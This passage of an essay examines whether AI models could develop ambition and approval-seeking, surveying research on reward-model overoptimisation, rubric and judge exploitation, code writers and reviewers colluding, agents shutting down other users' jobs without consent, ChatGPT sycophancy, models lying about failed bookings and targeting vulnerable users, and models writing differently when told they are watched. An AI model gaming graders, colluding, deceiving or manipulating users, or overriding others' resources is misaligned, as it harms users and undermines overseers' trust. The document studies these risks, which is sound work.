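It also gives the model no experience of other people uniting against it. A reward model can give a domineering answer a low score, but it can't warn or organise other graders. If a model learned to seek power from another source, such as human writing, its training might not have included the social pressure that has kept ambitious people in check. Other restraints remain, since human writing also contains plenty of warnings about tyrants, and developers can penalise attempts to gain power or act together to retrain or withdraw a model.

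### When training does supply allies and rivals

Different training setups reproduce different parts of human politics. The argument below is based on how the rewards work, and experiments on language models could prove it wrong.

In *self-play*, a model competes against copies of itself. If the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0, the two sides average 0.5 however good they both become. Each side can always gain by beating the other, so self-play restores the rivalry that separate scoring removes and avoids the ceiling that it imposes. But a two-player game has no third party to recruit as an ally, and self-play can make a program extremely good at chess without giving it any aim outside chess.

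Training in a team with a shared reward does the reverse. Each agent has teammates whose success counts as its own, but it didn't have to win them over, and they can't switch sides. Competing teams would add rivals, but agents still wouldn't have to win or keep their allies. Coalition politics requires at least three agents with separate rewards who can choose whom to help. If developers trained agents on the contest between Max, Ed and Jo and rewarded each for its own share of the meat, they would reinforce whatever messages won Jo's support, as well as abandoning her whenever that got the agents a larger share.

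Recruiting a grader becomes possible when the grader is another model that is itself in training. Suppose one agent writes code and another reviews it, and the code is faulty:

| Reviewer's decision | Writer's reward | Reviewer's reward for accuracy | Reviewer's reward if it shares the writer's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Reject | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A reviewer rewarded for accuracy has reason to reject the code. If developers instead reward the whole team whenever code passes review, the reviewer has reason to approve it, and training can teach the writer and reviewer to collude. A reviewer whose weights stay fixed can't learn this, but it could still side with the writer if it already sought reward for every copy of itself, like the beyond-episode reward-seekers discussed earlier.

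Human graders have interests from the start. A rater paid per item may prefer answers that are quick to check, and training would then favour short answers. The model would suit the rater better, but the rater would not become its ally, because someone who sees one answer from an unnamed model can't return the favour, though a user who rates the same assistant for months could. Human graders can also restrain a model that is fooling them by talking to each other and reporting it, which a lone reward model can't do.

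Training several learners together doesn't guarantee that any of them will form alliances. An ally has to treat partners differently from outsiders, and the small networks in Lin's reputation game failed to learn to do this with standard training methods.

### What agents do when their users compete

Deployed language models already face rivals, because people send their own agents to use the same budget or calendar. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested five recent models in 77 such situations, comparing a team in which each user had a separate agent with a single coordinator that served everybody. They varied the instructions, tools and permissions but did no training, so the results can't show what a model would learn from competition.

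In one test, 4 to 16 researchers had jobs to run overnight on a shared computing budget that was too small for all the jobs. Agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible result with Claude Opus 5 and 12% with Claude Sonnet 5. The coordinators achieved 64% and 32%.

GPT and Qwen agents did behave like bullies, shutting down or shrinking other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 did this 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same situation, so a developer who rewarded the group's total output might reinforce the interference. Another model judged whether the agents had consent, and the researchers didn't check its judgments against human judgments.

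But many agents did nothing. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. In another test, agents arranged group meals and trips, and one user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The request nearly always reached the agent that placed the final order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent placed the order before the message was in its context. The researchers reran Claude runs that had failed, this time blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages. Agents then met the request in 73% of the Opus 5 runs and 62% of the Sonnet 5 runs, compared with 46% and 30% when the runs were repeated without the block.

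An appointed leader also helped Claude teams with the computing budget at every team size, even when it could only give advice. The researchers gave this agent no jobs of its own and told it to get the most value out of the budget. It held its position because the prompt assigned it, not because it had won supporters or beaten a rival.

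## Does it matter that the grader does not learn from being fooled?

People who win support by pretending have to keep pretending in front of others who are trying to detect it. Suppose half the cooks in a town are good, and at first only the good ones wear tall hats. Diners learn to trust hats, so the bad cooks buy them too, and soon a cook in a hat is no more likely to be good than any other cook. After some bad dinners, the diners talk to each other, stop looking at hats, and start to admire cooks who can rescue a split sauce at the table.

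The sauce works better than the hat because it is harder to fake. If being taken for a good cook is worth v, only good cooks have a reason to give a signal when

cost to a good cook < v < cost to a bad cook

A hat costs good and bad cooks the same, so diners can't use it to tell them apart. A good cook can rescue a sauce in a minute, but a bad one would need years of practice to do it. Biologists and economists call this *costly signalling*, although the signal can take an honest person very little effort. Once diners insist on such signals, learning to cook well may be the easiest way to look like a good cook.

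Similar reasoning applies to loyalty. If Jo only pretends to care about her friends, and each pretence has a 5% chance of being exposed, she has about an 8% chance of keeping up the act fifty times without being caught. If her friends gossip, she will lose all of them after one slip. Really caring may be less trouble, which is one possible reason people feel loyal instead of just calculating when to act loyal.

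This is an argument from incentives, and audiences are far from perfect. Flattery often works, a swindler can move to another town, and suspicion favours better liars as well as honest people. But an audience that learns at least makes each trick less useful as more people use it.

### What happens when the errors stay put?

A reward model that developers never retrain keeps making the same errors. If it scores long answers too highly, it will continue to do so no matter how many long, useless answers it has scored. Training strengthens whatever behavior scores well, so the model being trained keeps getting rewarded for exploiting the error.

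In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how much damage this does. Human judgments were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these labels to train smaller reward models, the *proxies*. They then optimized language models against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

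The proxy's score went on rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. In *best-of-n sampling*, a model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. The gold score then followed

R = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far a model has moved from its starting point. α describes how fast quality improves at first, and β describes how fast the proxy's errors offset that improvement. The curve is an upside-down parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β). With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, quality peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. At d = 4, all of the improvement is gone. For reinforcement learning, the formula was R = d(α − β log d), which also rises and falls, but more slowly.

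Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any that the proxy learned from. If longer answers were always better in its training data, for example, it will give high scores to length, and optimization will eventually produce answers so long that the extra length no longer helps. The frozen proxy will keep raising its scores as answers get longer, even after a person would get bored. Random mistakes in the proxy can't explain the fall. If its score is true quality plus random noise, and both follow bell curves of the same width, half of any gain in the score is real, so optimization is wasteful but never makes the answers worse.

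Newer graders show the same pattern as the older models in that experiment. Some developers now use a language model that marks answers against a *rubric*, a list of criteria. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports experiments with graders that had known biases, such as favouring answers that contain self-praise. The biased score kept rising while a score without the bias levelled off or fell. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar divergence in models that work with images as well as text.

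A grader's worst flaw isn't necessarily the one that training finds. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small model on maths problems with a language model as judge. They predicted which flaw it would exploit from a quantity they call *exposure*:

exposure = answers per training step × how often the model tries the trick × how often the judge accepts it

Each training step used 256 answers. Suppose one trick appears in 4% of answers and the judge accepts it 30% of the time, so it is rewarded about three times per step. A second trick fools the judge 90% of the time but appears in only 0.3% of answers, so it is rewarded about 0.7 times per step. Training should find the first trick sooner, although the second exposes a worse flaw in the judge.

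The model learned to exploit a flaw in 12 of 36 main runs, and in all 12 the first trick to take over was the one with the highest exposure. In two further runs, the researchers blocked the trick that had taken over before. The model learned a different one, and exploitation started only 10 steps later in one run and 20 in the other, out of 300.

Lyu and colleagues had to plant the tricks in the model to get these results. The model hardly ever produced them on its own, and control runs without planting showed no exploitation. One of their judges almost never accepted a trick, and no model learned to exploit that judge. A grader doesn't have to learn from being fooled if it is very hard to fool. A program that checks a difficult calculation can therefore push a model towards real skill, much as suspicious diners push cooks, as long as getting the right answer is easier than finding a bug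 in the program. But the researchers tested a small model and looked for only 14 known families of tricks, and a more capable model might find others.

### How static are real graders?

Many developers update their reward models. They collect fresh comparisons of the latest model's answers, train a new reward model on them, and train the language model again. If the last round produced bloated answers, people can mark them down in the new comparisons, so the grader learns from being fooled, but only one round later.

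Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If developers cover the same distance d in k rounds instead of one, the final gold score increases by

β × d × log k

Each doubling of the number of rounds therefore adds the same amount. The estimate assumes that α and β are the same in every round. The estimate must fail at some point, because otherwise developers could improve a model without limit by retraining the grader more often.

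Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds with small models, again with a gold model in place of people. In the first round, pushing the model far enough made its gold score collapse below zero. By the fourth round, every method of retraining the reward model that they compared from a fresh start kept the score positive even when the model was pushed far. But the improvements shrank after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth with every method they tried.

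Training each reward model on all the comparisons collected so far, not just the latest ones, and restarting the language model from its original state in every round worked best. Models that continued from their previous weights had trouble unlearning the habits that had fooled the previous grader.

A reward model with this longer record still differs from a human audience. Its training data contain evidence against a trick but don't record which model used it, so the same model's next trick gets no extra scrutiny. And when developers restart the language model each round, each model is trained against only one version of the grader.

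More comparisons also make a reward model safer to optimize against, but the benefit grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, argue that the best achievable improvement grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that developers allow. If K is small, the model can't move far enough to use what the reward model has learned. If K is much larger than log M, extra optimization mostly exploits errors. Their experiments went from 600 comparisons to 300,000, and the peak improvement followed the predicted curve closely. That is 500 times as much data, but it raises √log M by only about 40%. The comparisons came from a gold model, and the law has yet to face a test with human preferences.

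### When users do the grading

Users seem more like a human audience than paid raters do, because they can talk to each other and stop using a product that annoys them. But training usually uses only their clicks.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict when people chatting with Meta AI would mark a message with a heart emoji, called a love reaction. Users do this for about one message in a thousand. The researchers combined this model with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, and tested three versions of the chatbot on real users, with at least a million prompts for each.

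| | No weight on love | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love reactions, compared with the first version | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Helpfulness score, compared with the first version | – | −4% | −16% |

People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to get one. The reward model learned this association, and the chatbot began saying goodbye to people who weren't leaving. When one user typed gibberish several times, the most heavily trained version answered each message with a warm farewell. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the first version.

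A host who sends guests away because they say nice things as they leave will soon have no guests, and can learn from that. The reward model couldn't, because it had learned from past reactions and stayed fixed during training. Users did give more hearts, though. The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Users may have liked the tone, and the goodbyes may have contributed very little to the 28% increase in hearts.

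OpenAI had a more serious problem in April 2025, when an update to its GPT-4o model made ChatGPT noticeably more *sycophantic*. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations may also have increased the sycophancy in some cases. OpenAI calls this an early assessment, and because it changed several things at once, the episode can't show how much the ratings contributed.

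Before the launch, the model did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users. It finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and began withdrawing it the following Monday. An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

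The New York Times later interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Slashdot's summary, *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns, but the company overruled them because tests showed that users kept coming back. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), which carried the same investigation, reports that company leaders were getting puzzling emails in March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. The problem therefore began before the April update.

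People in an audience can compare notes, and testing a model on separate users removes this defence, which is one of the main ones a human audience has. If a chatbot tells Ed that his business plan is brilliant, he may well press thumbs-up. He might change his mind if he heard that it told Max the same about a much worse plan. But the ratings are counted before users have compared notes, so the total reflects their first impressions. In April, people at OpenAI looked at the overall pattern and withdrew the model. This was outer-loop selection, the choice among finished models, and it happened after the training reward had already favoured the flattery.

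OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to let behavioural problems block a release. When training GPT-5, it scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had retired GPT-4o and that GPT-5 had reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds. Outside research also found that later models were less likely to reinforce delusions. At least 13 lawsuits allege that GPT-4o caused harm.

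A sycophancy score is a sensible response, but it is another grader with its own errors. A model could learn to earn a good score by disagreeing about small things while still agreeing about whatever matters most to the user. That is a guess, and the reported improvements suggest that the score has mostly worked.

### Learning whom to fool

A model can find out more about a user than about a paid rater, because users reveal a lot during a conversation. When a rater reads a single answer, the model usually has no information about that person, so it can only exploit weaknesses that many raters share.

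Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied this with simulated users. They started with a small model that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked with other language models, which played the users and rated the conversations. The researchers then trained the model towards the best-rated conversations and away from the worst. The four settings were therapy-like talks, travel bookings, advice about risky choices, and political questions.

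Harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds and became more extreme. In the booking setting, the booking tool failed with an error the user couldn't see, and the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of travelling. In the political setting, it learned to agree strongly with even the most extreme views.

In one version of the therapy setting, only 2% of the simulated users gave good ratings to a model that encouraged their destructive habits. The model learned to recognise them from their background information, encouraged them, and treated everyone else properly. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity were no worse than before. In a village, the other 98% might hear what the model had told the 2%, but thumbs-up ratings don't carry that information from one user to another.

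The researchers then had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data, which helped in some settings but not reliably. In the booking setting, as with the maths judges, blocking one exploit led to another. The model stopped lying about bookings and relied on talking people out of them, which the filter was less likely to catch.

Williams and colleagues prompted the simulated users to give exploitable feedback, so the experiment can't show how many real people would reward such behaviour. It does show that a very small share may be enough for a model to learn it, provided the model can distinguish them from other users.

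### When does it pay to change the grader's mind?

Most of the models so far exploited judgments without changing them, but ambitious people also try to change what others admire. A courtier who dances well can persuade others that dancing matters, and he benefits because he is still at court when their tastes change.

Williams and colleagues' advice setting contained something similar. The simulated user was unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. If the user went ahead, the experience was pleasant, which could raise the user's ratings for the rest of the conversation. The model learned to leave out the risks, so more users went ahead. The researchers admit that this setting is unrealistic, but it makes the incentive easy to see. Here is an invented example:

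| First message | Rating now | Rating of the next message | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest about the risks | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Leaves the risks out | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

If developers reward each message only for its own rating, training favours honesty, by 0.6 to 0.5. If they reward the first message for the whole conversation, training favours leaving the risks out, by 1.4 to 1.2. The user is equally easy to influence either way, but only the second method rewards the first message for the benefit it produces later.

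Graders differ on both points:

| Grader | Can an answer change later judgments? | Does training credit the answer for the change? |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen reward model or test suite | No | No |
| Reward model that developers retrain between rounds | Yes, through the new comparisons | Usually not |
| User who rates several messages | Yes | Yes, if the messages share a reward |
| Public that uses a released model | Yes | Usually not, though developers may keep the model in service |

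The feedback in the second row doesn't reward a model for changing raters' taste. Suppose a model's confident style gradually teaches raters to prefer confident answers. The next reward model will score confidence more highly, so the next language model will be more confident. But training rewards these later answers for suiting the new taste, not for creating it. An answer that changed raters' taste but lowered its own score would still lose out, for the same reason that short-sighted learners don't give up reward now to gain more in later episodes.

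An audience that learns makes pretending harder and persuasion more valuable. A frozen grader removes both effects, which leaves flattery and other exploits as the main danger. A long conversation with one user can make persuasion valuable again without making pretending much harder, because the user can change their mind but may have nobody to discuss their doubts with. That combination could be worse than either a frozen grader or a community whose members talk to each other, though this is an inference from the incentives. Williams and colleagues trained over as many as ten steps and found no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with one or two. They attribute this to unstable training and expect manipulation to become more effective as the methods improve.

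## Where does the human wish for approval come from, and could a model have it without that history?

People care about approval even when nobody is there to give it. Ana may scrub the back of the restaurant fridge when no one will check, and feel pleased. Steven Byrnes thinks this feeling has the same source as the pleasure of being praised, an inborn signal he calls Approval Reward. He also thinks prestige-seeking mostly grows out of this signal. If he is right, whether a model could have human-like ambition depends partly on whether it has such a signal or has picked up the behaviour without one.

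### An audience in the head

Byrnes describes the brain as a reinforcement learner with a built-in reward function. Pain counts against an action, food counts in its favour if the person is hungry, and dozens of other inborn likes and dislikes work the same way. He says Approval Reward is strongest when two people are paying attention to each other. Ana's brain generates a reward if Zoe seems happy while dealing with her, and a penalty if Zoe seems unhappy. Their size depends on how much Zoe matters to Ana and whether Ana sees her as a friend. Praise from a chef Ana admires has a large effect, while an enemy's disapproval may not hurt at all.

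The signal also responds to imagination. Ana gets a weaker version of the reward just by picturing how she would look to Zoe at this moment. Byrnes wouldn't be surprised if many people did this 10,000 times a day, mostly without noticing. The signal also discourages people from breaking rules in secret. A secret misdeed can feel bad even though nobody will ever find out, just as someone sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside may stay nervous even though they know the spider can't get out.

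Byrnes derives several familiar motives from this signal. People who like Ana tend to feel good when they think about her, so she finds it rewarding to be liked and admired, and she seeks prestige. If Zoe admires cooks who waste nothing, Ana has a reason to save her carrot tops, which is how people come to follow norms. People are selective about whose norms they follow. For example, 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds and ignore 40-year-olds. When Ana saves the carrot tops alone and imagines Zoe's reaction, she feels pride.

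Other theorists think the goal of all this behaviour is prestige, so Ana enjoys bringing Zoe good news because Zoe will think more highly of her afterwards. Byrnes thinks Ana enjoys it because Zoe is happy now, and that any rise in standing is a by-product. He calls this a minor dispute because both theories predict nearly the same behaviour in people. The difference could matter more in a machine. A system that is satisfied each time it pleases a user has only a wish for approval. It would be ambitious if it treated pleasing users as a way to raise its standing.

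One of Byrnes's readers objected that the signal can't explain how people began to punish rule-breakers, because scolding a liar wins approval only if onlookers already take scolding as a sign of honesty. Byrnes replied that people first got angry for ordinary reasons, such as two sisters quarreling over whether their parents should buy pizza or sushi. Such quarrels taught everyone that getting angry at something shows that you dislike it. People could then impress someone by getting angry at whatever that person disliked. The reader found this plausible.

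Byrnes attributes dominance to a drive to feel feared, which is separate from Approval Reward. He suggests that sociopaths have a very weak Approval Reward, but that some may still have a strong drive to dominate. If so, one kind of ambition doesn't need a wish for approval.

The brain circuit Byrnes proposes is hypothetical. He places it in a handful of neuron groups in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which nobody has identified. He models it partly on hunger, for which researchers have found one group of neurons that is active in hungry animals and a neighbouring group that is active in full ones. He argues mainly that a single mechanism would explain a lot of social behaviour, but he admits there could just as well have been several.

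### How can a fifteen-year plan pay off today?

Ambition often requires years of work before any reward. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes gives the example of an 18-year-old who plans to become a doctor in 15 years and starts by taking a chemistry class.

A reward that came only on the day she qualified would be about 5,475 days away. With a discount factor of 0.99 per day, it would now be worth

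0.99^5475 ≈ 10^(−24)

of its full value, or about a trillionth of a trillionth. For it to keep even half its value, the daily discount factor would have to be about 0.99987. Ordinary trial and error couldn't have taught her the plan either, since she has never become a doctor before.

Byrnes's solution is that each step brings an immediate reward. She tells her parents about the chemistry class and they are delighted, or she imagines how impressed they will be. If she gives up 2 units of fun to spend an evening on chemistry and the real or imagined admiration is worth 3, she will study even with a discount factor of zero. Krueger's short-sighted learners had no such immediate reward for cooperating.

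In this example, the audience supplies some of the foresight. Her parents are pleased about the chemistry because they know where it leads. A grader does the same for a model when it scores the model's work on what that work will probably achieve. But approval would reward her for buying a surfboard instead if everyone she admired had dropped out to surf.

Byrnes claims that people almost always start long plans because of immediate approval. As evidence, he cites people's suspicion of plans that seem to lack it. When someone takes a high-paying job to give the money to charity, outsiders tend to assume that they really want the salary and the status. The practice became more common after a community formed that admired it. But such a community also spreads the idea and gives advice, so the practice's growth is weak evidence for an approval signal in the brain. People also persist with plans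 out of fear, love or curiosity, and nobody has measured how much approval contributes.

### What would a reward button teach?

Byrnes doubts that rewarding a machine whenever it behaves well would do for it what approval does for people. In the same essay, he imagines secretly pressing a reward button each time he notices his robot following a rule. He expects the robot to learn to want to be noticed following the rules, and to be willing to deceive. If the robot could see the button, it would come to want the button pressed, and might eventually grab it.

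The two kinds of reward differ most when nobody is looking:

| What happens | Reward from the button | Reward from the inborn signal |
|---|---|---|
| Follows a rule and someone notices | Yes | Yes |
| Follows a rule and nobody notices | None | A little, from imagined approval |
| Breaks a rule and someone notices | None | A penalty |
| Breaks a rule and nobody notices | None | A small penalty, from imagined disapproval |

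With the button, the robot loses nothing by breaking a rule in secret. The inborn signal responds to a person's own thoughts, which people can't easily hide from their own brains.

People can still get around their wish for approval. Byrnes notes that they avoid thinking about those they have let down, decide that a critic is an enemy, or find new friends who admire what they already do. One reader reported replacing the person whose approval they used to imagine with a fictional character of their choosing, and then starting to feel proud of selfish acts, which had almost never happened before. This is a single anecdote, but it suggests that an imagined audience can become very different from any real one.

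Most graders that developers use are more like the button. A test suite runs a model's code but doesn't have access to the model's reasons for writing it, and a human rater who reads only a summary won't know about a shortcut that the summary leaves out. In principle, developers could calculate part of the reward from a model's internal activity. But Byrnes says that nobody knows how to build Approval Reward into a machine, which wouldn't grow up with a human body in a human society. He also isn't sure that doing so would be safe.

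He based his prediction about the button on how reinforcement learning works, and he made it about agents that learn mainly from reward. A language model has already been trained on an enormous amount of writing by people who do feel pride, so it begins reinforcement learning in a different state from the robot.

### What did evolution install?

How much a model would need to copy depends on what evolution gave people. The essay on status described earlier holds that evolution connected human planning to something close to the concept of status. Byrnes replied that people don't need the concept. Suppose Bob wants to sit at the popular table at lunch and dreams at dinner of being a film star. An observer would call both wishes status-seeking, but Bob may never have connected them. He could find each imagined future attractive just because the people in it like him. The essay's author answered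 that many people steer towards prestige so reliably, in such varied surroundings, that some unspoken concept probably links these wishes.

The two views make different predictions about approval that doesn't raise a person's standing. An AI companion that praises its user all day provides approval but doesn't raise the user's rank among other people. Many people should find such a companion very satisfying if they are born with a liking for approval, but the praise should soon feel hollow if they are born with a drive for status itself. Byrnes mentions addiction to flattering digital friends as a possible example.

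The psychologist Cecilia Heyes gives upbringing and culture a much larger role. She argues that people inherit general kinds of learning that other species share, rather than mental machinery specialised for norms, and that children build an explicit understanding of rules by talking and dealing with the people around them. An inborn liking for approval could still be one of the things that children learn from.

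People may also need no special drive for status, because influence over others helps with almost any goal and anyone who plans ahead will discover this. Byrnes disagrees. He accepts that a perfect planner could seek approval only when it was useful, but people plan badly, especially when young. People who can't feel pain are often careless about injuries even when they know the consequences, and he thinks people without a direct liking for approval would similarly neglect their friends.

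These accounts have different implications for a model:

| What people inherit | What a model would need in order to behave similarly |
|---|---|
| A reward for others' approval | A similar reward, or enough examples of people who have one |
| Something close to a concept of status | The concept, which text can teach, and a link between it and the model's plans |
| General learning abilities, with norms learned in childhood | Plenty of contact with human norms, much of it available in text |
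| No special drive, because standing is useful for most goals | Long-term goals and the ability to plan for them |

The right-hand column, which is inferred from the accounts, suggests that a model could acquire at least some human status behaviour without a history of rivals, mates or descendants. A very capable planner might also need approval less than people do, and drop status behaviour whenever it stopped being useful.

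### Can a model pick up the behaviour from text?

A child who hears an uncle boast doesn't automatically boast too, because the brain has no simple way of converting the speech it hears into the muscle movements that produce speech. In a language model, the same operation predicts the next word and produces it. Another essay by Byrnes, *Foom & Doom 2*, calls this "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior" and argues that language models owe much of their competence to it. A model that can predict how an approval-seeking person would write can therefore write that way itself, even if it has never been rewarded for winning approval.

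In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that the model behind a chatbot learns to simulate many characters as it learns to predict text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. One of their examples is a short story partly written by a version of Claude that had not yet had this later training. In the story, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. A model that can write this story must already have some representation of rivalry and ambition.

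Chatbots show signs of being built from human characters. When someone asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending machine told a customer it would deliver products in person, in a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Characters can also come from fiction about machines. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about not revealing a secret goal, the model continued by giving the goal as making paperclips, a stock example from stories about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that later training had rewarded that goal. They expect dangerous behaviour in such systems to come from familiar traits, and they list ambition first.

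Their account also suggests how ambition could hitchhike on training for approval: when training reinforces an answer, it strengthens whatever kind of character would have given that answer. Suppose that 10% of the characters a model might be playing are hungry for status, and that these flatter the user 40% of the time while the others do so 10% of the time. (These numbers are invented.) After one flattering answer, the chance that the character is hungry for status rises to

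(0.1 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 31%

Marks and colleagues think the evidence doesn't quite support treating training purely as this kind of updating, but something like it does happen. Models trained to write insecure code later expressed a desire to harm people in unrelated conversations. The effect disappeared when the training prompts asked for insecure code, because obeying such a request doesn't suggest malice. If human writing links flattery to ambition, a model rewarded for flattery might become ambitious for the same reason that these models became malicious, but nobody has tested this.

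There is more direct evidence that one relevant trait comes from text. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for sycophancy inside a model with 7 billion parameters, using copies saved at 17 points as it learned to predict text. They had each copy write about a character who always agrees with people and about one who doesn't. The difference between the model's average internal activity in the two cases gave them a direction, v. They then added this direction to the activity h while the model wrote:

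h + c · μ · v / ‖v‖

Here μ is the usual size of the activity and c sets the strength of the push. If the model becomes more sycophantic, the direction represents something that influences its behaviour.

The researchers found directions that could steer some traits after only 0.22% of the text-prediction stage. Directions from early copies could still steer the finished chatbot, so later training had not created these traits from scratch. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers weakened the effect of the sycophancy direction, and reinforcement learning on checkable problems then weakened it slightly more. In this model, approval training didn't create the capacity for flattery. The results were broadly similar in a second model of about the same size. However, a model that flatters users when researchers steer it may not do so otherwise, and agreeing with users is very different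 from wanting their admiration.

Models also react to being told that they have an audience. *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) reports that language model agents wrote in systematically different ways depending on whether the prompt described monitoring or isolation. When the researchers reworded the description of isolation, the language fell between the two. The paper compares this to the sociologist Erving Goffman's account of how people perform in front of others and relax backstage. But people behave differently when watched whether or not they have a conscience, so the change alone can't show which kind of person a model resembles. Researchers could learn more from which rules a model still follows when it believes it is alone.

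### What happens when a model is told that it is junior?

Barkett (2026), in *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, tested whether models treat one another according to rank. He adapted a 1972 experiment in which people made a judgment, saw a partner's judgment, and could then change their own. Two instances of a model, with no shared memory, each rated how positive a film review was on a scale from 0 to 1. Barkett then told each instance its own status and its partner's, showed it the partner's rating, and let it revise its own. He counted any change towards the partner's rating as deference.

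Some pairs were two instances of GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. Others paired it with the older and weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each row covers about 500 trials:

| Pair | Labels | First model deferred | Second model deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two instances of GPT-4.1 nano | First senior, second junior | 24.1% | 59.2% |
| Two instances of GPT-4.1 nano | Equal | 42.5% | 44.1% |
| GPT-4.1 nano, then GPT-3.5 Turbo | First senior, second junior | 37.1% | 77.6% |
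| GPT-4.1 nano, then GPT-3.5 Turbo | Equal | 75.7% | 77.9% |
| GPT-4.1 nano, then GPT-3.5 Turbo | First junior, second senior | 77.1% | 74.1% |

When two identical models were labeled senior and junior, the senior deferred about 18 percentage points less than it did under equal labels, and the junior about 15 points more. A hierarchy therefore appeared between two systems that had no past and nothing to compete for.

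Barkett concludes that real differences in capability outweighed the labels. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weaker model, deferred in about three-quarters of trials, even when it was labeled the senior. But the figures don't fit this conclusion very well. If capability were decisive, the stronger model should have deferred much less than the weaker one when their labels were equal, but it deferred almost as often. The senior label also cut the stronger model's rate from 75.7% to 37.1%.

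Some of this may simply reflect how often the models disagree. Two copies of the same model will often give a review the same rating, so neither has a different rating to defer to. Different models probably disagree more often, which alone could raise both rates in mixed pairs. The experiment also never paired GPT-3.5 Turbo with a copy of itself, so it can't show whether that model defers to stronger partners or just changes its ratings easily.

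Even the clear result is about deference rather than ambition. The prompts called one instance a "senior expert and team leader" and told the models whose judgment took precedence. A model that follows instructions would defer whether or not it cared about rank. In a pilot study, Barkett described only credentials and expertise, and the gap between the two instances was 6 points, which could easily have been chance (p = 0.23). People, by contrast, often defer to credentials that are irrelevant to the task.

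An ambitious junior would try to become the senior. Barkett's juniors had no way to do that, and neither role brought any benefit or lasted beyond the trial. A test of ambition would let the junior trade something, such as accuracy on the task, for the senior role. If it kept making that trade when the role didn't help with anything it had been asked to do, it would show an interest in rank itself.

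The experiment can't show where the deference came from either. The models' training text almost certainly included discussion of the 1972 study and much other writing on status, and OpenAI had also trained them to follow instructions. Barkett suggests testing models whose training text leaves out social psychology. Running the experiment on a model before and after instruction training would also help separate the two sources.

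### Would it survive heavy reinforcement learning?

If a model does pick up approval-seeking from text, the reinforcement learning that follows could preserve the human pattern or erode it, and developers are using more and more of this training. Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect the pattern to last. Later training may mostly bring out abilities the model already has. And because characters are a convenient starting point, training is likely to adapt them instead of building a new kind of agent, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers. They add that their theory did not seem to predict behaviour any less well during 2025, when this later training grew substantially, though this is the impression of three researchers rather than a measurement. They also think a massive further increase could weaken the pattern.

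A reader of *the persona selection model*, an online version of the paper, called this question especially important. The reader cited the scenario *AI 2027*, in which reinforcement learning eventually uses more computing power than text prediction and begins to change what models are like.

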